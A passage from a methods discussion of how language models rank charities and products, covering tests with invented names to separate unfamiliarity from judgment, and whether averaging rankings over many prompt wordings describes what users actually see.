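The last row both adds facts and removes the names, so comparing it with the first would mix the two effects. Adding the facts alone moves the Net Fund from 31st to 22nd, which suggests that the model had too little information about it. Removing the names as well moves it to 6th.

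That second move might still have happened because the model learned something bad about the Net Fund, which could be true and relevant, or because it ranks any unfamiliar charity low. Testing with invented names can distinguish these explanations. Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed the names on one page while keeping its facts. The page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. Rewriting the text to appeal to AI systems without changing the facts made almost no difference.

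The researcher can replace only the Net Fund's name with several invented ones, leaving the other 59 charities as they are. If the fund now ranks near 6th, the low rank was specific to the Net Fund. If it stays near 22nd, any unknown name would have ranked about as low, and the gap is little evidence of how the model judges the fund's work. Chu and Hou searched the web for their invented brands and tested whether the models recognized them, and invented charities need the same checks. Using a real charity's name is riskier, because Monaco and colleagues' results suggest that a product drops further in the ranking when its brand doesn't fit it.

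None of these tests can find an error that the model and the experts share, because such an error leaves no gap to investigate.

### Does an average over prompts describe anything real?

One objection to this procedure is that it combines answers from 24 ways of asking the same question, while a donor types one question and reads one answer. The combined ranking may therefore not match any ranking a user sees.

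Two studies support the objection. Blumer and colleagues compared their 50 versions of a question and concluded that the choice of prompt switches individual preferences on or off. An average over the versions would show a weak preference where some prompts produce a strong one and others none. Avelar Menendez and colleagues found the same problem in rankings of language models by human voters, where a single overall rank would hide differences between types of prompt. Among ten models, Grok-4 ranked first for prompts that called for specific answers, with an interval that included no other rank. For prompts about real-world tasks, it ranked ninth, with an interval from fourth to tenth.

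If the aim is to describe what users see, the prompts should come from what users type. Monaco and colleagues randomly sampled search-engine terms used in Italy, at different levels of popularity, and had a language model turn each into a question. A study of charities could do the same and weight each kind of prompt by how common it is. If 80% of donors asked for lists, 10% for scores, and 10% for pairwise comparisons, the Well Fund's average rank would fall from 25th to 35th.

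The prompts people use often don't state the experts' criterion, so a gap in the answers may matter a great deal to the charities concerned without showing that the model disagrees with the experts. Testing for disagreement requires wordings that state the criterion, even if few donors would type them. The average over those wordings estimates what stays the same when irrelevant details change, and isn't meant to describe any actual conversation. The results for each cell show how much the average leaves out.
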